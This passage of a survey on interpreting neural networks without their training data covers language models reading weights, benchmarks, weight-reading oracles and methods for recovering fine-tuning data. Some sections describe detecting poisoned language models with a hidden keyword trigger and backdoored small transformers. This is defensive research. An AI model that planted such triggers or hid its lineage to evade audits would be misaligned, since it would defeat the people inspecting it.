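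Even so, the audit shows that a correct guess about a network's task doesn't prove that the language model inferred it from the weights. An investigator with an undocumented network can repeat the question with the outputs renumbered, and again with the weights shuffled. If the class names stay attached to the same output numbers, or the answer stays the same after the weights are shuffled, it probably came from the language model's prior knowledge.

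### Unfamiliar games and poisoned models

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game experiment three times per network. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly all 12 times, and both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights. Other models relied more on default answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80 per cent. Those answers would have looked correct if the experiment had used only Pac-Man networks.

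A few successful runs can also mislead. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could do the task. Goworek and colleagues found that it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when the weights were shuffled. The model got some information from the weights, but it was wrong more often than right.

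They also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, with much less training, had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

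In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly but never noticed that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. In the third game, the player is stuck on the middle row and fires up or down. Astra worked this out in one of three runs, noting that "up" and "down" had strong weights although the player never left the row. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra mostly reads the layout of the board from the input layer and misses how the game works.

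Missing how something works is a serious problem in a safety audit. The same team trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, poisoning one model in each pair so that it would write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra read the weights as text, without running code. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training, though in that case the two models came from separate training runs and differed in many ways. When the poison came from a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 out of 10 runs. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

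Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it took a few rare tokens to be the trigger because their embeddings had been trained in one model but not in the other. These tokens more likely came from the gibberish, which could include any token in the vocabulary.

### When the model may run code

With Python, a language model doesn't have to do arithmetic unaided and can use the matrix methods from the previous section. In the original experiments on small text models, Astra found the attention heads that copy earlier text by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. It did this without being prompted to use the method. Maier reports that Astra's list of heads exactly matched the measured heads in all three models.

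Goworek and colleagues had Astra and Opus 5.5 translate a Breakout network into ordinary Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, Astra had written this network itself, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, so a trained network would be much harder to translate.

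Two benchmarks cover more tasks. One is *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which has 42 tasks, ten of them reading tasks. It also lets the language model use code but not run the network it is studying. For example, the language model has to identify what a small network was trained on, or find induction heads in a transformer whose input and output layers are missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 for reading, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470, the lowest of five models.

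Each model had only one or two attempts per task. The scores are lower bounds because a run flagged by the automated audit counts as 0 until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. Marasini and colleagues also rearrange the units of each network so that a model cannot rely on remembered positions. A model could still guess in the way Ahmed found, because rearranging the units does not make a game less familiar.

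Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra access to Python and let it run each network up to 50 times. Their benchmark has 210 tasks, which include repairing and building networks as well as reading them. Across all kinds of task, Astra passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determine the answer. In one such task, Astra had to work out after how many steps each output would repeat in a network of about 20 units containing six counters. The answer can exceed ten trillion. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights, calculated when the cycles would coincide, and solved all 20 instances without running the network.

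On the reading tasks, it passed 125 of 186 instances:

| What fixes the answer | Passed | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 40 | 40 |
| The weights and stated statistical assumptions | 20 | 20 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 65 | 126 |

The example network's nine numbers likewise do not show which inputs it will receive.

In one of the hard reading tasks, which resembles Ahmed's label permutation, Astra had to name the shuffled outputs of a network that recognises 12 breeds of cat and dog. Code made the arithmetic easy, but Astra still had to work out which breed each output stood for, and it did this by comparing weights. It passed 2 of the 12 instances in which it was told three of the names or none. Mixing up one pair of similar breeds was enough to fail an instance.

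Running the networks may help. Across all tasks that depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41 per cent of instances when it didn't run the network and 20 per cent when it ran it at least once. The tasks differed, so this is only an association. Newer models also do much better. On 30 instances from ten tasks, Astra passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had chosen instances on which Astra did worst, which exaggerates the gain. All their trained networks were small, with at most about 400,000 weights.

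### A model trained to read weights

Astra and Opus are general-purpose models, whereas *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, specifically to read weights. Researchers had already trained language models to describe activations, but a Weight Oracle receives only weights, as vectors rather than text. A learned conversion turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as the language model's token vectors and adds a tag identifying the matrix. The networks it reads are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, each trained to sort short token sequences into ten classes.

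The first goal was to predict a network's output on a given input. Kabra and colleagues trained the model in four stages:

1. Given a random matrix W and a list of numbers h, say which entry of W·h is largest.
2. Calculate all the entries of W·h.
3. Calculate the queries, keys and values of an attention layer.
4. Do these calculations for real trained networks, a new one at every step.

In the first stage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 10 per cent, for some 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92 per cent. But when Kabra and colleagues asked for the result of a whole MLP in a single pass of the language model, accuracy stuck at 45 per cent. An MLP adds its result to the list h that enters it, and a classifier given only h reaches 45.1 per cent. The language model had learned to answer without using the weight matrices.

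The solution was to split up the calculation. The language model does one matrix multiplication per pass, five in total, and ordinary code handles the steps in between. For the example network, the language model would calculate x1 + x2 for each unit, code would add the biases and apply relu, and the language model would then calculate h1 − 2·h2. With this division of labour, accuracy on unseen networks reached 99 per cent. The bottleneck was composing the steps, not reading the numbers. (Code could do the multiplications too, of course. The experiment tested whether a language model can learn to use weights at all.)

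Opus could work through the problem over a whole written reply, so a limit on single passes does not apply to it directly. Still, it too was good at individual sums but poor at following them through several layers.

Kabra and colleagues then trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network has dead neurons. The training networks had harmless defects but no backdoors (hidden triggers that force a chosen output). The researchers scored new networks by how suspicious the oracle's answers were. For backdoors with the trigger in the first position, the backdoored network scored higher than the clean one in 93 per cent of pairs. Across four types of backdoor, it scored higher in 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

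Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the second figure to 73 per cent. Most of the questions concern statistics such as the size of the weights, so being able to calculate outputs helped little. A hand-made statistic beat the oracle on the backdoors that the statistic suited best, but did no better than guessing on backdoors designed to leave only a faint trace, where the oracle scored 77 per cent. At the setting where it caught 94 per cent of first-position backdoors, the oracle also flagged one in five clean networks. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in every weight this way would take too much compute for networks with more than a few million weights.

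## What the training history would explain and how much of it can be recovered

Someone who has examined a network's weights may be able to explain what it computes and how its parts do so, but not why training produced those parts. Some researchers argue that we should ask why first, either because the answer is shorter or because the other answers are unreliable without it.

### A short recipe for a long list of numbers

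Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Students can learn what the code does, but nobody can explain in comparable terms how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the training code is compact, while the trained weights may have no compact equivalent. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list of rules is known for Go. However many rules a Go player has written down, adding more would still improve their play, and a network that plays well has to contain a great many rules. Lillicrap and Kording think object recognition is similar, because most of the information the network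 needs comes from the world, and much of the world consists of unrelated particulars. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but they couldn't have worked this out from a general principle.

Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved that a short description is impossible. They say that a good one would let programmers write a powerful network without training it.

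Nobody has yet passed this test with a large trained network. Astra's translation of a Breakout network into Python comes closest among the results described so far, but the network was unusually simple and Astra had written it itself. The decomposition of a small language model into about 10,000 pieces is more like what Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

Their argument applies to complete descriptions, though. One part of a network can have a short explanation even if the whole does not. In GPT-2 Small, for example, one sentence describes most of the effect of the attention head that suppresses repetition. The recipe is also short only if we leave out the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that there is no straightforward way to communicate the contents of a large dataset. Islam and Zaman found that the data is also what developers tend to withhold.

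### Leftovers and side effects

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, has a different objection to studying only finished models. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she argued that investigators can misjudge what a model's parts do now, because training can leave behind structures the model no longer needs, much as humans still have a tailbone. Early in training, language models rely on short sequences of words, and parts that served this early strategy may survive. Other structures may be side effects that never served a purpose.

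Disabling a part of the network and checking whether the output changes may not reliably identify such parts. Saphra argues that this puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so it may behave erratically regardless of what the part was doing.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives an example from BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads link a verb to its subject or object. In 2019, one team found that these heads' attention matches a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and another found that removing them harms the model more than removing other heads. These results suggest that BERT uses the heads to handle grammar, but they could also hold if it no longer does. The model might have developed a better method later in training, when the old heads were already so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them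 would still do damage.

Angelica Chen, Saphra and their colleagues looked for other kinds of evidence:

- They compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with more of this attention structure had neither lower prediction error nor better scores on a test of grammar.
- They trained BERT again and saved checkpoints. The structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, at the same time as a sharp drop in error. Grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.
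- They changed the training to discourage the structure, and grammar scores stayed poor throughout. When they encouraged it instead, the structure and the jump in grammar scores both came earlier.

Comparing finished models suggested that the structure was unimportant, but the training experiments showed that BERT needs it to acquire grammar. Those experiments are less informative about whether the finished model still uses these heads when it processes a sentence. The 2019 removal experiment tests that more directly, despite its weakness. The strongest evidence came from retraining the model, so even a complete set of old checkpoints would not have provided it.

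*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML that Saphra co-wrote, distinguishes between asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input and asking why it developed that behaviour. An answer to the first question is useful to a company that has to vouch for a product, but it covers only one set of weights. An account of the training process would apply to every model that the process produces.

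They give units that respond to a single class of image as another example of a leftover. These units once looked like a promising way to interpret image classifiers, but work from 2021 found that they harm performance, and work from 2023 traced them to early training.

Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. Developers can already predict the final pretraining error fairly well from the model's size and compute budget, but most other properties are harder to predict. Without training a large model, nobody can reliably predict which passages it will memorise, even given the whole dataset and its order. Nor does anyone know what proportion of women an image generator's training data should contain for it to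 draw women at a chosen rate in each profession. Using the chosen rate itself does not work. So someone with a biased model's full training data would still have to work out how the data led to the bias.

Biderman and colleagues argue that a statistical theory of training is possible because such theories succeed for other random processes, such as those in genetics. Some sceptics think networks are too complex, or training too random, for this to work. Even a theory that predicts what usually happens may not explain why a particular model has a particular unit, especially since the details vary between training seeds.

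An investigator can guard against some mistakes without knowing a model's training history. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and heat maps over images give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. Anyone who has the model's architecture can therefore run a method on a copy with random weights and check whether the results look equally convincing.

### What a part does and why it is there

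The main reply to these critics is that how a mechanism works is a separate question from how it arose. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood more than two centuries before Darwin explained how organs evolve. Saphra agrees that some claims need no training history, such as that a unit is active when a certain property is present, or that some information is still accessible inside a model.

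Some of the disagreement comes from the word "function", which philosophers of biology understand in two main ways. On the causal-role account, as *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains it, a function is any causal role that a trait or mechanism plays within a complex system. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a beating sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. A heart that cannot pump still has that function, so we can say it is malfunctioning.

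Interpretability researchers mostly use "function" in the causal-role sense. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this idea to neural networks, treating a part's function as the role it plays in a mechanism through its activities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing a component by what causes it to activate, what happens afterwards, or preferably both. An investigator can find out both without the training history.

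The second unit of the example network shows what each account allows one to claim.

| Claim about h2 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It cancels the 2 from h1 when both inputs are on | The weights |
| It helps the network detect "exactly one input is on" | The weights, and the fact that inputs are always 0 or 1 |
| It is there because cancelling reduced the error in training | Checkpoints or new training runs |
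| It malfunctions when both inputs are 0.5 | A standard for what it should do in that case |

The first two claims are about h2's current role, and the third is about selection. In the fourth case, h2 is 0 and the network's output is 1. On the causal-role account, h2 is doing what its weights determine. To apply the selected-effects account, we would need to know whether training favoured h2 for lowering the output on inputs like these. An investigator can instead supply a standard, such as the developer's stated purpose, and report that the network falls short of it, but that would not explain why h2 exists.

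It is also debatable whether training is a form of selection. Stricter versions of the selected-effects account require things that reproduce. Looser versions require only a population in which some members last longer than others because of what they do, and connections in the brain could count as one. Training usually adjusts a single set of weights step by step, with no obvious population of competing alternatives. Even someone who had watched h2 develop would therefore need a further argument to say that it is "for" cancelling.

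The accounts also differ over by-products, such as the misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" that Turner and colleagues found. The weight has an effect, so we can describe its current role. But if it arose only from interference between features, it has no selected function, and an explanation of what the model learned about "IN" should leave it out. Turner and colleagues recognised the problem because they had the training data.

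Claims about what a part of the network does now also need care. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress that if changing a part changes the output, this shows that the part matters, but not what it does. The rest of the network may also react to the change, as when later parts sometimes compensate for a disabled attention head.

If we set h2 to zero and test the four inputs from the first section, only the output for two active inputs changes, from 0 to 2. This result fits two explanations of h2. It could be a switch that subtracts 2 when both inputs are fully on, or it could subtract twice the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. We can distinguish these with inputs of 1 and 0.5. Setting h2 to zero then raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5, which fits only the second explanation, because removing a switch would have made no difference.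 Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which one first states what operation a part performs and then derives what should and should not change.

So the reply to Saphra succeeds in principle, because facts about what h2 does now do not depend on its past. But the training history can still be good evidence about what the model does now, because an investigator can use it to decide which inputs to try and which parts might be leftovers. Even someone who cares only about current roles therefore has a reason to recover what they can of that history.

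### Estimating the mixture of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is the easiest stage to recover. It trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. Developers often release both the original (base) model and the fine-tuned one, and subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the total change that fine-tuning made.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use this change to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains, such as sports news and business news. Their method has five steps:

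1. Choose the candidate domains and collect an equal number of labelled examples from each.
2. Blend the weights of the two models in 15 different proportions, to stand in for the missing checkpoints.
3. For each blend and each example, calculate which small change to the weights would reduce the error on that example fastest. Score the example by how far this change points towards the fine-tuned model.
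4. Rescale the scores at each blend so that they run from 0 to 1, and average them within each domain.
5. Convert the averages into shares that add up to 1.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

blend = (1 − a)·base + a·fine-tuned, with a between 0 and 1

score = −gradient · v / (length of v), where v = fine-tuned − blend

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the change v is (3, 1). Suppose also that, near the base model, a sports article would push the weights in the direction (1, 0) and a business article in the direction (0, 1). The length of v is about 3.16, so the scores are 3/3.16 = 0.95 for sports and 1/3.16 = 0.32 for business. Sports articles match the change better, which suggests that the data contained more of them.

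Step 5 is harder to justify. The simple version makes each share proportional to exp(average score / temperature), where the investigator chooses the temperature. With one article per domain, rescaling turns the two scores into 1 and 0. Sports then gets a share of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. The alternative is to fine-tune the base model repeatedly on known mixtures and train a small network to convert the scores into shares.

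Huang and colleagues tested the method on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small. They treated each class label in four text datasets as a domain, which gave three to ten domains per dataset. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The error below is the average difference between a domain's estimated and true share, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

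| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Count examples whose error fell after fine-tuning | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple conversion | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained conversion | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP, trained conversion, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The two WARP rows without real checkpoints each show the best blending method. On BERT, the trained version cut the error of an equal-shares guess by about 70 per cent, but the simple version did worse than counting examples. On GPT-2, the best version cut the error by about a third. With ten domains, it was barely better than guessing equal shares (0.064 against 0.069).

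Real checkpoints gave worse results than the blends, so losing the checkpoints does no harm, at least for this purpose. Huang and colleagues suggest the checkpoints did worse because actual training is noisy, whereas the blends lie on a smooth path.

An investigator would usually have less to work with than the experiment provided. WARP needs the base model and a list of the right domains, with examples from the same source as the real data. If the list omits a domain, the estimated shares still add up to 1, so the total does not reveal the omission. The trained version also learned from models that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way as the test models, on data from the same source. They have not tested WARP on large language models, whose fine-tuning typically goes through several stages with different objectives.

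### Finding texts that would have the same effect

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to find actual texts instead of proportions. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for texts that would together move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. It also blends the two models to replace missing checkpoints. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model first labels the public texts, because the investigator does not have the true labels.

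SELECT builds its set one text at a time and keeps a running total of the weight changes that the chosen texts would cause. At each step, it adds the text that best improves the match between this total and the real change. Picking the texts with the best individual scores works badly because those texts tend to resemble one another.

In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news articles into four topics, and SELECT chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on the chosen passages reached 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 66 per cent with randomly chosen passages, 48 per cent with the passages that had the best individual scores, and 88 per cent with the real data. On a task with 14 classes, accuracy was 60 per cent with SELECT's passages, 40 per cent with random passages, and 88 per cent with the real data.

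The texts SELECT chose were good substitutes for the real ones, but they were only slightly closer in meaning to the real texts than randomly selected texts were. On the news task, the measured distance from the real texts was 1.11 with random selection and 1.07 with SELECT. In a separate check, it fell to about 0.69 when Morris and colleagues replaced all the recovered texts with real ones. An investigator could use SELECT to find data with a similar training effect, but this would not show that the model saw those passages. SELECT does get closer to the real data if the public collection includes it.

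SELECT assumes that the investigator knows the base model, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Getting the optimiser wrong seems to matter little. Morris and colleagues tried every pairing of three optimisers for the original and the new model. The new model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, ranged from 1.97 to 2.73, compared with at least 3.39 for random selection.

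### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The two methods above start from candidate domains or texts. If the fine-tuning was narrow enough, an investigator may not need any candidates. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the residual stream in the middle layer at the first five tokens. For each position, they calculated

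average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

The result is a direction, which Minder and colleagues interpret by converting it into tokens, for instance by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the direction represents. They also add a multiple of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added the direction, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

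To test how informative these clues are, GPT-5 was given them and asked what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and many had learned false facts or harmful advice. With the clues and five prompts to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and largely correct description in 30 per cent of cases with the clues and 1 per cent without them.

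The base model can be an earlier ancestor of the fine-tuned model instead of its immediate parent. For ten of the models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned version with one from before chat training, and GPT-5 did about as well as it had with the immediate parent.

The traces appear to be a kind of overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all shared a topic, so the model could reduce its error by representing that topic regardless of the input. In two of the three models tested, removing the direction made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. Mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning weakened the traces, even at one part in ten. With equal parts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left minimal traces or none. A clear result is therefore good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but without one we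 can infer little about what a model learned.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

All three methods need a base model, and a developer may not say which one they used. If an investigator has a candidate with the same layer sizes, they can test it by checking whether similar units are in the same positions in both models. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so two models trained separately from random weights would not be expected to match in this way, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. Its weights also tend to stay close to the parent's, according to earlier research that Minder and colleagues cite.

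To run the test, the investigator measures how similar the incoming weights of each unit in one model are to those of the unit at the same position in the other. They then shuffle the second model's units at random, say 999 times, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the highest similarity, so it would do so only about one time in 1,000.

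The example network is too small for this because its two units have only two possible orders. In larger layers, the more likely difficulty is deliberate concealment, since a developer can shuffle the units before release. The investigator then has to match up the units before comparing them. This matching makes a high similarity less surprising, so the simple calculation no longer holds.

A positive result shows that the models are related, but not how. Either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third model. Two models that started from the same random weights might also pass the test. Release dates may help decide between these possibilities.

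### Evidence that needs no base model

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, in *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), inferred training settings from a single set of weights. They trained about 16,000 small image classifiers with settings chosen at random from options that included five datasets, three optimisers, four activation functions and four ways of setting the initial weights. They then trained other classifiers to predict these settings from the finished weights.

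For networks with the same architecture, the predictions were fairly accurate for every setting tested except batch size (the number of examples processed before each update). Simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, were often nearly enough for these predictions. The most useful evidence about the dataset was in the first layer's filters, which reflect how strong the edges in the training images are. The evidence about the optimiser was mostly in the biases. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent of a typical network, contained some information about most settings.

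This method uses thousands of other networks whose history is known in place of the base model. The classifier can only choose among settings it has seen, so it would assign a network trained on a sixth dataset to one of the five it knows. The largest network had about 390,000 weights, and training thousands of networks the size of a modern language model is infeasible. Sometimes, though, one stored number is enough to reveal part of a network's history. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, used a running variance to work out how briefly two of Ahmed's networks had trained.

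A language model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is another source of evidence. It normally comes with the weights, since the model can't process text without it. Many developers build tokenisers by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. The finished tokeniser lists the merges in order, which ranks the pairs by how common they were.

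Suppose that "th" makes up 30 of every 1,000 adjacent pairs in English and none in Polish, while "sz" makes up 1 in English and 12 in Polish. (These figures are invented.) If p is the English share of the sample and the tokeniser merged "th" before "sz", then

30·p ≥ 1·p + 12·(1 − p)

so p is at least 12/41, or about 29 per cent. Each further merge adds another condition, and a tokeniser with tens of thousands of merges can narrow the range considerably.

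As with WARP, the investigator has to supply the candidate languages or subjects and typical text from each. The estimate also describes the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Some developers reuse another model's tokeniser, so the merges reflect someone else's data. The weights can provide a partial check, because a token that never occurred in training may have an embedding that looks untrained.

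An investigator can also try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most methods measure how well the model predicts the text, which works poorly for pretraining data. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such tests barely beat guessing. The reasons they give include the size of the datasets and how rarely models train on the same text more than about once.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, extract more information about the training data from the weights by training the model further. They give it the beginning of each candidate text and reward it for continuations that resemble the real one. They expect texts from the original training to be easier for the model to reconstruct than other texts.

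On a hard test with Wikipedia articles, the method scored a text from the training data above one from outside it in 60.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did much better on data from late in training, reaching 98.4 per cent for a model that had learned from reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. It also reached 92.4 per cent for scientific papers in the pretraining data of Olmo 3, but the papers from outside the training data were all more recent, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

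### What remains out of reach

WARP, SELECT and the activation-difference method depend on the change in weights or activations, which an investigator can't calculate without a base model. For pretraining, the base is the set of random initial weights, which is unavailable unless the developer has published it. Drawing new random weights would not help, because their units would not correspond to those of the trained model. The tokeniser may give a rough idea of the languages in the pretraining data, and tests on individual texts may occasionally identify one that was included. None of the methods described here can recover the overall make-up of a large model's pretraining data from its weights.

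The order of events is even harder to recover, and a base model would not help much. In BERT, the grammatical attention heads appeared suddenly after about 20,000 steps. Blending the first and last weights gives a straight line between them, which would not show when the heads appeared or what followed. Without checkpoints or the means to retrain the model, an investigator who suspects that a part is a leftover from earlier training has to test what it does now, on inputs they choose.

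## Choosing inputs when the training data is unknown

Most methods for explaining a network need its activations, which exist only when the network is run on an input. The inputs an investigator chooses for this form a probe dataset. If the investigator can't sample them from the training data, they have to guess which inputs matter, and a poor guess can lead to a clear but wrong explanation.

To see how this happens, suppose one investigator tries only (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the example network, and another tries only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

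| Probe dataset | h1 | h2 | Output | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Both units detect that both inputs are on, and the network ignores them |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | h1 does all the work, and h2 is dead |

Each conclusion fits everything that investigator saw, and both are wrong.

### Public corpora

The easiest choice is a public collection of text or images. Such collections are large, and for a language model they probably overlap with the training data, since developers rely heavily on web text. But any one collection may cover only a narrow range of inputs.

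Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. One corpus consisted of Quora questions, two of text from Wikipedia, and one of text from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations in the final layer at the marker that BERT places before the first word. They then chose units at random and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

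In the Quora corpus, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia corpora, they began with dates, and in the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or case. Other units' patterns also varied by corpus, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora.

The patterns within each corpus were real. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for units, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Both also found one in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a unit has a special role.

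Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region of that space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share some feature, and that feature depends on the corpus. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

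BERT was trained on Wikipedia and novels, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the illusion. Even an investigator with the training data could fall for the illusion by looking at only one part of the data.

A mixed corpus reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and found that the top examples for each unit it studied came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

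Image classifiers have the same problem. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier twice, once with labelled photographs from the ADE20k dataset and once with those from Pascal. One of the paper's methods names each unit after the labelled object that best matches its activity. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. For example, unit 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit could respond to both objects, but units usually scored below the method's threshold for the other dataset's label.

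Another method finds a direction for each concept. The two datasets, Pascal and ADE20k, gave almost unrelated directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), though each direction recognised its concept fairly well in its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because concepts appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs are in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, and "dog" was among the main concepts in the Pascal explanation of corn fields. They advise using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, which is hard to do when the training data is unknown.

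### Inputs from the expected use

An investigator who wants to know how a model will behave in a particular job can use inputs from that job. The choice of inputs matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because they learn their features from the model's activations on those inputs and may miss anything that rarely occurs in them.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, compared autoencoders trained on web text and on chats, using a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. The autoencoder trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was too coarse, and adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour less effectively than adding the refusal direction. The autoencoder trained on chats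 was better both at rebuilding the direction and at changing the model's behaviour.

Choosing inputs from the model's expected use requires the investigator to know what that use will be. Features found in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that features for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently between datasets. Inputs from normal use are also unlikely to include a secret trigger, such as the keyword in the poisoned models that Goworek and colleagues studied.

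### Text from the model itself

A language model can also generate its own probe dataset. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the start-of-text token and let them continue. They reasoned that a model learns the distribution of its training data, so its own text can stand in for data that the developer has not released. They collected about 100 million tokens from most of the models and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations.

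To judge whether one corpus is better than another, we need to know how much the features vary when the corpus stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the features matched.

Cho and colleagues used this kind of comparison as a test. For each corpus, they trained two autoencoders with different seeds, paired their features, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared features. The Pile and FineWeb are public corpora.

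| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
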